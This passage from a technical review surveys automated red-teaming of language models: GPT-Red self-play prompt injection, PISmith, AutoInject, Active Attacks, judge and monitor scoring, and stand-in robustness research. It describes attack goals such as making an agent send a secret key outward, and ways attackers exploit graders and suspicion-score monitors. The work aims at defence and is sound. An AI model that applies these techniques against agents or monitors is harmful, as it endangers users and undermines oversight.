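OpenAI's GPT-Red applies self-play mainly to prompt injection, but also to jailbreaks, which try to get a model to help with requests it should refuse. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it was far more skilled from the start than the small attackers in the previous experiments.

Each round begins with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. The training system chooses a defender to do the task, a place where hostile text could appear, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it can alter. It can use a tool to try an attack on the defender, see what the defender did and revise the text. It then submits a final attack.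 The system discards the trials, inserts this attack and lets the defender continue the task from that point. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the hostile goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and also completes the user's task. Without the second condition, the defender could become robust by doing nothing. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

The trials also make a cold start less likely. Suppose one attack in a hundred works on a defender, and works every time. An attacker that submits its first idea succeeds 1% of the time, and 7.7% of its groups of eight are informative. If it can test 50 independent ideas and submit one that worked, it succeeds about 39% of the time, and about 98% of its groups are informative. The true gain is smaller, because in practice the ideas are not independent and an attack that worked in a trial may fail on submission.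 Learning from each trial can also help. In one of OpenAI's tests, an untrained attacker with a fixed number of queries did better when it revised its attack after each result than when it made separate attempts.

### Checks on what counts as an attack

A real attacker controls little of what an agent reads, so the training system restricts GPT-Red in the same way. GPT-Red may change one tool response or a small set of unimportant files, but not files such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the data it replaces. Ordinary code and language models check these conditions, and an attack that breaks them earns a reward of 0. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject requests that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something like a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing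 new from the answer.

An attacker rewarded for breaking the rules learns tricks that work only in training, so these checks also help attacks transfer. They cannot catch everything. In one case, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. A success like that exposes a flaw in the grader, and a developer who counted it would overestimate how vulnerable the defender was.

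### One defender or many

In OpenAI's preliminary self-play runs, the attacker often collapsed into a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defender, even though that defender kept learning. The researchers then switched to a population of defenders, including models that were highly robust to different types of attack. An attacker facing this mix does better by probing each defender and adapting than by relying on one attack that works fairly well on all of them.

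For the final run, OpenAI used a suite of its past models, up to and including GPT-5.5, as defenders. Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders as learning alongside the attacker, but they don't report how many did so and how many stayed frozen. GPT-Red's curriculum may have come partly from the defenders' improvement and partly from the differences in strength between older and newer models. The published results don't show how much each contributed, and few other organisations could afford to repeat so large a run.

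### What carried over between defenders

OpenAI studied self-play more closely in smaller experiments where a system message gave the defender a rule, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker tried to make the defender break it by writing a less privileged message. The attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the defender learned to resist one kind of attack and the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and some of the more complex ones only later, as intended in a curriculum.

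The researchers then tested attackers saved at different points in training against defenders saved at different points. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender. But in Go, the cyclic-adversary got worse against older KataGo networks as it improved against newer ones. The defenders in OpenAI's test were snapshots of a single run, so they were closely related, like the KataGo defenders in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds. The result is good evidence that self-play need not make an attacker forget, but it doesn't show how the attacker would do against an unrelated model.

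OpenAI also trained attackers without training a defender alongside them. These attackers did well against the model they had trained on but worse against other models, and they were more likely to end up using only a few strategies. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for this finding, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Individual attacks carried over less well than the attacker's general ability. An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that worked on one often failed on the other eight. OpenAI saw this as a good sign because the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks. It is less encouraging for a developer who hopes to collect attacks on a weak model and reuse them on a strong one. The skill of probing a defender may transfer even when the attacks don't, just as the idea behind the ring attack in Go transferred better than the trained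 network. To use that skill, a developer has to let the attacker query the real safeguard. Replaying stored attacks could make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

Stored attacks work well on weaker models. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Nested failures would produce this pattern, but so would many other relationships between the models. The result also doesn't show whether practice on a weak model helps against a strong one.

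GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live agent. Andon Labs had built the agent to talk to customers, set prices and order stock. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The simulation closely mirrored the real agent and had not been weakened, so the test shows only that an attack can still work despite small differences between the practice target and the real one.

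### Training GPT-5.6 on the weaker attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In part of the evaluation, the researchers measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against a defender over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. This reverses the roles in training an attacker against a weakened safeguard. The researchers also held back one dataset from each type of task and everything related to agentic coding. GPT-5.6's robustness rose above 50% on these held-out tests and reached 89% on the best of them.

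Practice against weak attacks therefore helped against strong ones, though between about a tenth and a half of the held-out attacks were still graded as successes. Some of those may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%. But the stronger attacks came from the same attacker as the weaker ones and may have used similar strategies, which would make the test easier than one with an unfamiliar attacker.

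In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in a replica of a prompt-injection contest, with full use of its trial tool. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained on models up to GPT-5.5, so the GPT-5.6 result also measures transfer to a stronger target, though pessimistically, because GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's own attacks. In Go, the cyclic-adversary likewise won few games once KataGo had trained on ring attacks, but further training made the adversary effective again. Wallace and colleagues don't report training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6. Yin and colleagues' curriculum-trained attacker was much more successful against two GPT-5.6 models, but on a different benchmark.

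OpenAI expects each more robust model to provide a better training signal for the next attacker. This can continue only while the attacker sometimes succeeds. If GPT-Red succeeded in 4% of attempts in every scenario, about 28% of groups of eight attempts would be informative, which is plenty to start from. But according to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in the user's own message, succeed only 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6-Sol. At that rate, about 0.4% of groups would be informative, and the next attacker would begin close to a cold start.

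### Giving the attacker a head start

Self-play can also stall early if the attacker is too weak. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker alone first, then trains the attacker and defender in turn, ten steps at a time. Without the attacker-only stage, the defender came to dominate, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks.

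The defender learned little from attacks it could easily defeat. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time against defenders trained without the attacker-only stage, compared with 21.8% for the full method. These are averages over three runs, and the results without the first stage varied widely (a standard deviation of 16.9 points), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The full method also did better on the other three safety benchmarks.

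In the attacker-only stage, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a relatively strong target produced attacks that were more effective and transferred better to unseen models. They used GPT-4.1 as the target, although the defender in the later stage was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training against a strong target was probably feasible because the reward also included a language model's grades of the attacker's prompts, for qualities such as staying faithful to the goal, so a failed attack could still receive some reward. An attacker with a reward of only 1 or 0 might have learned very little from the same target.

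### Active Attacks: making easy attacks stop paying

A developer can also retrain the defender only occasionally, mainly to stop the attacker from repeating the same attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters to write prompts that draw harmful answers from a small language model. The reward was based on the probability a classifier assigned to the answer being harmful. At the end of each round, the researchers fine-tuned the defender to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, so that those prompts stopped earning rewards. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and cleared its store of past attempts. They combined the successful prompts from every round and later used them as safety training data.

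Yun and colleagues built this on an existing method, a GFlowNet, which is supposed to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best ones. Even so, the GFlowNet tended to settle on a few easy kinds of attack when the defender stayed fixed. In their examples, it repeatedly produced prompts about finding out where someone lives, while the version with a changing defender also produced prompts about violence and hatred.

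To compare the two versions, they trained a separate defender on each version's prompts and attacked it with the other version's prompts. The attacks found with a changing defender succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on plain GFlowNet prompts. Plain GFlowNet attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the other defender. Both versions used the same number of reward queries, and retraining the defender added about 6% to the training time. The variety of the prompts increased each round and levelled off after five rounds.

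Defenders trained on the new prompts resisted 99.71% of attacks, compared with 91.00% for those trained on GFlowNet prompts, averaged over four defenders and attacks from all the methods tested. Both figures are slightly inflated because the test included attacks from the same method that had supplied the training data. Yun and colleagues also collected prompts by attacking a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to fine-tune nine larger models, the largest with 70 billion. These then resisted between 97.5% and 99.4% of attacks, while the same models fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts resisted between 56.2% and 99.7%. This is evidence that the training data transfers to other models, but it doesn't show that the prompts would have defeated the larger models before fine-tuning.

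Active Attacks reverses the usual order by starting with the unmodified model and making every later version harder to attack, so it doesn't help if the attacker can't beat the unmodified model. Resetting the attacker also throws away the skill it has built up. That loss was tolerable here because the defenders resisted only about 40% of attacks before any extra training. Against a well-defended model, a reset attacker would probably face a cold start again. AlphaStar's exploiters avoided this because they returned to weights that could already play the game well.

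### Whether a learning defender keeps attacks varied

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how much a learning defender increases the variety of attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one Llama model with 8 billion parameters play both attacker and defender. Its attacks were 21.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, whose attempts gradually converged on a few patterns. But the model reasoned privately before each move, and when the researchers removed this step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all. The changing defender therefore can't have been the only cause of the added variety.

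They also prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives every prompt an answer that the reward model rates as safe. The defender can always earn a reward of 0 by refusing, so its equilibrium reward is at least 0. The attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, so if some prompt drew an answer that scored below 0 for the defender, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium. In practice, attacks from WildJailbreak still succeeded 24.0% of the time against the trained defender, compared with 43.2% for a similar defender trained on a fixed set of attacks.

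Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs and found that the variety of attacks still fell. By the end, attacks written for the same goal were 61% to 63% as spread out in meaning as the untrained attacker's. Meanwhile, the median success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%, and the share of informative groups rose from 39% to 89%. A developer who watched only those two measures would have thought the runs were going well.

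A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared learning and frozen defenders directly. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 89% of its original variety against a learning defender and 50% against a frozen one. After 24 updates, the difference had largely disappeared. There was only one run of each kind, but the result suggests that a learning defender delays the loss of variety without preventing it.

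The defender in these runs learned rather little. It had one short update for every two of the attacker's, using at most 64 successful attacks each time. Tava found that even just after a defender update, attacks similar to earlier successes remained 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than attacks similar to earlier failures. If the defender learns to resist a few examples but not their close variants, training puts little pressure on the attacker to find different kinds of attack. OpenAI's population of defenders and the resets in Active Attacks both increase that pressure, but none of these studies compares the two.

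## Training on the real safeguard with richer feedback

A developer can avoid the transfer problem by training the attacker on the real safeguard. This target has no artefacts from weakening, and any attack that succeeds in training has already beaten the safeguard at full strength. However, the attacker rarely earns a reward. Two prompt injection methods address this. PISmith helps the attacker learn more from the few attacks that succeed, and AutoInject ranks the attacks that fail.

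### PISmith: learning more from rare successes

Yin and colleagues designed PISmith after plain GRPO made almost no progress against the defended model Meta-SecAlign-8B. They attribute this to two problems. First, the attacker overfitted to the first few successful attacks, so its output became more uniform and it stopped exploring. Second, even when they kept the output varied, the many failures outweighed the few successes during training.

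At each step, the attacker writes 15 attacks for the same task, and GRPO turns their rewards of 0 or 1 into advantages. PISmith adds an exploration bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's choice of each next word is. The bonus is ten times as large when no attack succeeds as when at least half do. It switches off once entropy reaches a cap, because otherwise the text would become gibberish. PISmith also drops GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which has no particular skill at attacking.

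PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each success by up to five. If one attack in 15 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.74 and each failure about −0.27, so the 14 failures together balance the success. PISmith multiplies the success's advantage by about 4.5, to 16.7, and does not change the advantages of the failures. The multiplier shrinks as successes become more common and reaches 1 when half of the attacks succeed.

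It is probably important not to train on the failures. One method that Prakash and Buvanesh tried on their network puzzle gave failures very large weights when nearly every attempt failed, and the model began repeating the same characters.

The exploration bonus contributed more than reweighting. Plain GRPO had an average success rate of 5% on the 13 text benchmarks. Adding only reweighting raised it to 9%, adding only the bonus raised it to 57%, and adding both raised it to 87%. Reweighting helped a lot only once the bonus had produced some successes to reweight.

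### PISmith and an easier second target compared

Yin and colleagues used InjecAgent, the benchmark with two tools, to compare PISmith with RL-Hammer, which adds an easier target. The table gives single-attempt success rates as percentages.

| Target | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 11 | 86 | 95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 94 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61 | 95 | 100 |
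| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6 | 98 | 99 |

PISmith did best against all four models, but adding an easier second target had already closed most of the gap. Training on the real target alone had a much clearer advantage on the text benchmarks. On the hardest of these, in which the model answers questions about long documents and is told to output only the answer, PISmith succeeded in 61% of single attempts and RL-Hammer in 1%.

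PISmith also used fewer queries in training, with 15,000 to its target for the text benchmarks, while RL-Hammer used about 30,000, split between its two targets. PISmith therefore avoids the queries to the easy model, which usually cost less.

The attacker did not face a complete cold start against any of these four targets, since even plain GRPO ended with some successes against each. The attacker's instructions may have helped produce early successes on InjecAgent and the text benchmarks, where they recommended a general line of attack, which all the trained attackers shared. For AgentDojo, where the tasks are longer, the instructions gave only general advice, and PISmith succeeded in just 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano.

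Yin and colleagues raised that figure to 52% by adding training tasks from AgentDyn, while keeping the same target and algorithm. A more varied set of tasks may include some on which the real safeguard is easier to defeat. If so, a developer can get some of the benefit of a curriculum by varying the tasks instead of weakening the safeguard.

### AutoInject: comparing attacks that fail

PISmith needs a successful attack before it can reweight anything. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tried to get a training signal from failed attacks too. Their method, AutoInject, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a suffix of at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the end of a fixed, hand-written attack. It trains separately on each pair of user task and hostile task, and stops when a suffix works or after 260 queries to the target.

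AutoInject keeps the best suffix found so far. A second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix with it and estimates the probability that the new one is better. The total reward is

*R* = 0.7 × (hostile task done) + 0.3 × (user's task done) + γ × (probability of being better)

The weight γ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the queries and falls in steps to 0.1 by the halfway point. Chen and colleagues lower it so that real successes have the most influence once the attacker finds some.

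Even when all eight suffixes in a group fail, the judge usually gives them different probabilities, so their rewards differ and the attacker can still learn. However, if the suffixes also have the same effect on the user's task, the judge's probabilities alone determine the update. The update is then as strong with a judge weight γ of 0.1 as with 0.8, because GRPO cancels γ, just as it can cancel a small weight on the reward from a weakened version. Early in training, a failed suffix that the judge rates very highly can even earn slightly more than a successful one that it rates poorly.

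AutoInject's most notable result is against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger of the two defended Meta-SecAlign models. On 32 of AgentDojo's hardest cases, AutoInject succeeded in seven (21.88%), while five of six fixed attacks never succeeded and the sixth succeeded once. With so few cases, AutoInject's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%. The fixed attacks also could not adjust to the target as AutoInject did. RL-Hammer's 99% success rate against the same model was on the much simpler InjecAgent tasks.

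### What the comparison added

Chen and colleagues measured how much the comparison helps by removing parts of AutoInject and testing each version on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each version succeeded.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no comparison | 90.5 | 17.4 |
| Comparison without training | 88.3 | 19.4 |
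| Training without comparison | 95.1 | 25.0 |
| Training with comparison | 97.7 | 36.6 |

Nearly any method worked against GPT-4.1-nano. Adding the comparison to training raised the success rate against GPT-5-nano from 25.0% to 36.6%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that ranking failures helps when successes are scarce.

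The results also suggest that the comparison can help with some cold starts. The untrained attacker failed on more than four-fifths of the GPT-5-nano cases even with the full query budget. AutoInject trains on each case separately, so most of those cases probably began with no successes, and the full method solved some of them. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, so it is unclear how much the comparison contributed to the 21.88%.

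A developer who trains attacks on one real target can still have trouble reusing them elsewhere. Chen and colleagues took suffixes that had worked on five GPT-5-nano banking cases and tried them on eight other cases from all four AgentDojo domains. The suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the time against Gemini-2.5-flash and 48.3% against GPT-4o-mini, but only 10.0% against GPT-5-nano itself. In another test, with a single hostile task and 16 banking tasks, they succeeded 1.7% of the time against Gemini-2.5-flash. In the eight-case test, RL-Hammer did worse than these suffixes on four of the five models but better on GPT-5-nano.

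One family of nonsensical suffixes kept recurring. The most successful suffix worked in 70 of 949 cases against Gemini-2.5-flash and in two against GPT-5-nano. Chen and colleagues suspect that the family came from examples they had put in the attacker's prompt, so it may have recurred more because of those examples than because the models share a flaw.

### When the judge is wrong about a near miss

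AutoInject's judge is given the two tasks and the two suffixes, but not the agent's responses, so it cannot tell whether an attack nearly worked. It can only predict which suffix would work better. In effect the judge is a stand-in for the safeguard, and training on its predictions brings back the problem of transfer. If the judge gives higher ratings to suffixes that would fool an older model, the attacker will learn to write those.

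Judges make many mistakes even on the easier question of whether an attack has succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 model responses to attacks, all marked as harmful by an automatic judge. Human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). On a balanced selection, four other widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. An attack that makes thousands of attempts accumulates a judge's false positives, and optimising a judge's score directly favours attacks that exploit its errors.

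Some of those errors are easy to trigger. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges of reasoning problems accepted responses containing only an opening such as "Solution" as correct up to 80% of the time. Asking for a comparison instead of a score does not solve this, since *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges could be manipulated in both formats.

Comparisons may still be the better choice, especially if the judge can see how the target responded. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together. For harmful requests, their judge compared two attacks, along with the defender's responses, and chose the attack whose response complied more. An attack that got a partial answer could therefore beat one that got a flat refusal, but the choice between two flat refusals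 may be nearly arbitrary.

When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each response separately instead of comparing responses, training rewards were higher for both sides. But the resulting defender was less safe. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 30.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the defender trained with comparisons. The two sets of rewards came from different judges, so the higher rewards did not indicate progress.

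### Graded scores from the safeguard itself

A developer with full access can take a graded signal directly from the target. GCG, an older attack method, adjusts its text to make the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This gives a signal even when every attack fails, but the target can begin by agreeing without doing what the attacker wants, such as sending money to a particular account. On 80 AgentDojo cases with the small model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% and AutoInject in 42.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to GCG optimizing for agreement rather than for the attacker's actual goal.

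Monitors that give suspicion scores seem better suited to this, but training on their scores can favour the wrong strategy for the same reason that training on weakened versions can. Suppose a monitor scores attacks from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. The developer could reward each attack with 1 minus its score, so that an attack scoring 0.6 gets a higher reward than one scoring 0.9, although the monitor blocks both. This reward equals the attack's average success against monitors with every possible threshold from 0 to 1, so training on it is equivalent to training on many weakened and strengthened versions at once.

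For example, a strategy that always scores 0.55 never gets past the real monitor but earns a reward of 0.45. A strategy that scores 0.3 in one attempt out of 20 and 0.9 in the others gets past the monitor 5% of the time but earns only 0.13 on average. Adding a full point for each real success raises that average to 0.18, still far less than 0.45. The graded reward is useful if a small change would bring the first strategy under the threshold, but otherwise it leads the attacker away from the only strategy that works.

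More feedback can therefore make training worse, and the guarantees of reward-shaping theory don't cover bonuses that depend on the attack itself. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that more frequent rewards could lower the success rate on a task. In the network puzzle, training still failed when the learner received credit from a more capable model, and its answers often became meaningless repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the more capable model's approach to the puzzle was too different from the learner's.

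### When an easier target is still necessary

A developer can start by estimating how often the untrained attacker defeats the real safeguard. PISmith's training run for the text benchmarks made 15,000 attempts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, such a run would yield about 15 successes even if the attacker didn't improve, which may be enough for PISmith to learn from. At one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no successes is about 86%. The GPT-5.6 models were evidently closer to the second case, since PISmith alone scored zero against them.

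In the network puzzle, too, the four algorithms that failed on the large networks all learned to solve small ones, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. One algorithm that gives credit for individual steps needed fewer rounds of training than the plain method.

Comparative or graded feedback could remove the need for a weakened version, even when no attack succeeds against the real safeguard, if attacks with better scores are closer to succeeding. A developer can partly check this by having the judge rank past attacks whose results are known. A judge that cannot tell successes from failures is unlikely to recognise a near miss, although one that passes this test could still be wrong about near misses. Chen and colleagues did not test AutoInject on the GPT-5.6 models, so it is unknown whether comparisons would have helped an attacker start learning against them.

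The two approaches also work together. Yin and colleagues used PISmith at every stage of the curriculum that eventually defeated those models. An algorithm that can learn from rare successes allows larger steps between targets, so the developer needs fewer targets. Yin and colleagues did not run the same curriculum with plain GRPO, so it is unclear how much larger the steps can be.

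## Two experiments that varied the strength of the stand-in by degrees

A developer who weakens a safeguard to make it an easier target must also decide how much to weaken it. Auto-RT found that weakening a copy beyond a certain point stopped improving the attacks on the original. Two older experiments varied the strength of a stand-in over a much wider range and measured how well results obtained on it carried over to the model it stood in for. One used image classifiers, and the other used the models that score a language model's answers during training. Neither trained an attacker against a safeguard, but later researchers have tested both sets of findings on newer models.

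### Adversarial images and adversarial training

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or kinds of vehicle. An adversarial image is a picture altered in ways that people hardly notice but that make the classifier choose the wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks that wrong class in advance.

Someone who has a classifier's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect its output. This calculation shows which way to change an image even while the classifier still gets it right, so an attack that uses it has no cold start. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used it to adjust each image 300 times in a row, keeping every colour value within 16 of the original on a scale of 0 to 255. They altered every image using one classifier, the stand-in,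 and then tested it on other classifiers.

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on such images. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct class, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. For each image, the inner step finds the change δ, of total size at most ε, that raises the loss the most. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss (E) on the changed images. A higher ε therefore produces a more robust classifier.

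Springer and colleagues used ten versions of one network, ResNet50, with ε ranging from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. Their attacks could change an image by up to about 24 in total on the same scale, far more than even the most robust version was trained to resist.

### Slightly robust stand-ins transferred best

The researchers took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and assigned each image a random wrong class. The table shows the percentage of images that each target network put in the assigned class, for stand-ins at three levels of robustness.

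| Target | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50 V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Inception V3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| MobileNet V2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| NASNet Large | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| EfficientNet B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

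The first eight targets are convolutional networks, like the stand-in. The average success rate against them rose from 43% with the ordinary stand-in to 73% at ε = 0.1, then fell to 57% at ε = 1 and kept falling at higher levels. Attacks on ViT and CLIP, which are transformers, worked best at ε = 1 among these three levels.

The best level also depended on how the researchers made the images. The attacks in the table raised the stand-in's raw score for the chosen class. When Springer and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, a more common objective, ε = 1 beat ε = 0.1 on eight of the ten targets. So no single strength was best for every target and every attack.

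None of these targets had adversarial training, so the slightly robust stand-in was harder to fool than they were. A weakened safeguard, by contrast, is easier to fool than the full one. Springer and colleagues also tested this case by attacking networks adversarially trained with ε = 3. Images from the ordinary stand-in, the easiest to fool, did not transfer to these networks, but success rose substantially as the stand-in became more robust.

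### Shared features

Springer and colleagues explain the results in terms of features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. Some features are fragile, meaning small changes to the pixels can create or remove them. Ordinary networks rely on both fragile and robust features, while adversarial training pushes a network towards the robust ones.

To measure how far two networks share features, the researchers altered 990 images so that the stand-in's last layer before the output responded to each one as it did to one of ten target pictures. They then measured how similarly a second network responded to each altered image and its target, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of response. With VGG16 as the second network, the similarity was 0.33 for the ordinary stand-in, 0.53 at ε = 0.1 and 0.33 at ε = 5. With ViT, it peaked at 0.21, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 at the two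 ends of the range.

An attack on an ordinary stand-in can therefore succeed by changing a few fragile features that other networks hardly use. These features play much the same role as artefacts in a weakened safeguard. A slightly robust stand-in relies more on features that the other networks share. Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust stand-in ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary targets depend on, so attacks on it don't change them.

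Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak through two other properties. One is the stand-in's smoothness, meaning how little the most damaging direction of change varies between slightly different images. The other is how closely that direction agrees with the target's. They found that light adversarial training quickly makes a stand-in smoother and only gradually reduces the agreement. Stronger training adds little more smoothness and keeps reducing the agreement.

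If this is right, robustness matters only because it affects those two properties, and developers may be able to improve them in other ways. Zhang and colleagues did so by combining two training methods that smooth a network without using adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they limited the change to 4 out of 255 and attacked a ResNet50 target without choosing the wrong class in advance. The attacks succeeded 54.3% of the time with an ordinary stand-in, 59.0% with an adversarially trained one and 83.1% with one trained by the combined method.

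### Later tests on defended classifiers

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on ImageNet classifiers, also with a limit of 4 out of 255. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.4% of the time against an ordinary classifier, but only 2.2% of the time against one with a simple form of adversarial training. Using robust stand-ins raised the success rate against robust targets by about 6.5 percentage points on average, and attacks transferred better when the stand-in and the target had similar kinds of training. This supports choosing a stand-in whose robustness is close to the target's.

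Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that attacks made on adversarially trained stand-ins worked better than those made on ordinary ones, against both adversarially trained and ordinary targets. Adversarially trained targets correctly classified 48.1% of the images made on ordinary stand-ins, but only 13.2% of those made on adversarially trained ones. For ordinary targets, the figures were 32.9% and 26.6%.

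The figures for ordinary targets don't fit the pattern that Djilani and colleagues found, possibly because Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large. Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training of the stand-in added 3.5 percentage points to the success rate against VGG16 when the limit on changes was 4, and 34.8 points when it was 16. However, the first two studies also used different attacks and training methods, so the limit may not fully explain why their results differ.

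A fourth study found no consistent link between a stand-in's robustness and transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by robustness, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten to attack the others with nine methods. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten stand-ins, correlations this large could easily arise by chance, and if transfer peaks at medium robustness, the correlation could be near zero even though the two are related. The ten classifiers also differed in ways other than robustness, whereas Springer and colleagues varied the robustness of a single network.

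Springer and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Awad and colleagues all optimised each image separately. No attacker learned a strategy that it could adapt to the next target, so the reported transfer rates are for finished attacks. In the Go experiments and in OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, an attacker's methods sometimes carried over better than a trained network or a stored attack did. The image results may therefore understate what a trained attacker could carry over from a poor stand-in. They also provide no evidence about mode collapse, because nothing learned in one attack affected the next.

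### Reward models and over-optimisation

The second experiment varied the strength of an overseer. Developers often train a language model to give answers that people prefer, but asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. Instead, they collect a limited number of human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second language model that scores each answer. The first model then learns to give answers that score higher. If this training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

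Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human judges. They treated the judgements of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as correct. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these judgements to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored its answers with the gold model. Each small reward model corresponds to a weakened safeguard, and the gold model to the real one.

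They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest.

One example in the paper uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model of 12 million parameters. Among 10 answers, the small model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100, the small model's top choice was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model rather than whether the answers are correct.

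### How far the model has moved

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = E[ log( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ) ]

where π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model writes answer *y*, π(*y*) is the probability after optimisation, and the average runs over answers from the optimised model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gives only a tenth of its original answers, each ten times as often as before, has moved log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

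For best-of-*n* sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated the distance directly as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further for the same gain, so the distance is useful for comparing runs of one method but not the two methods with each other.

The curves take a simple form in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. With *R* as the average gold score relative to the original model, they are

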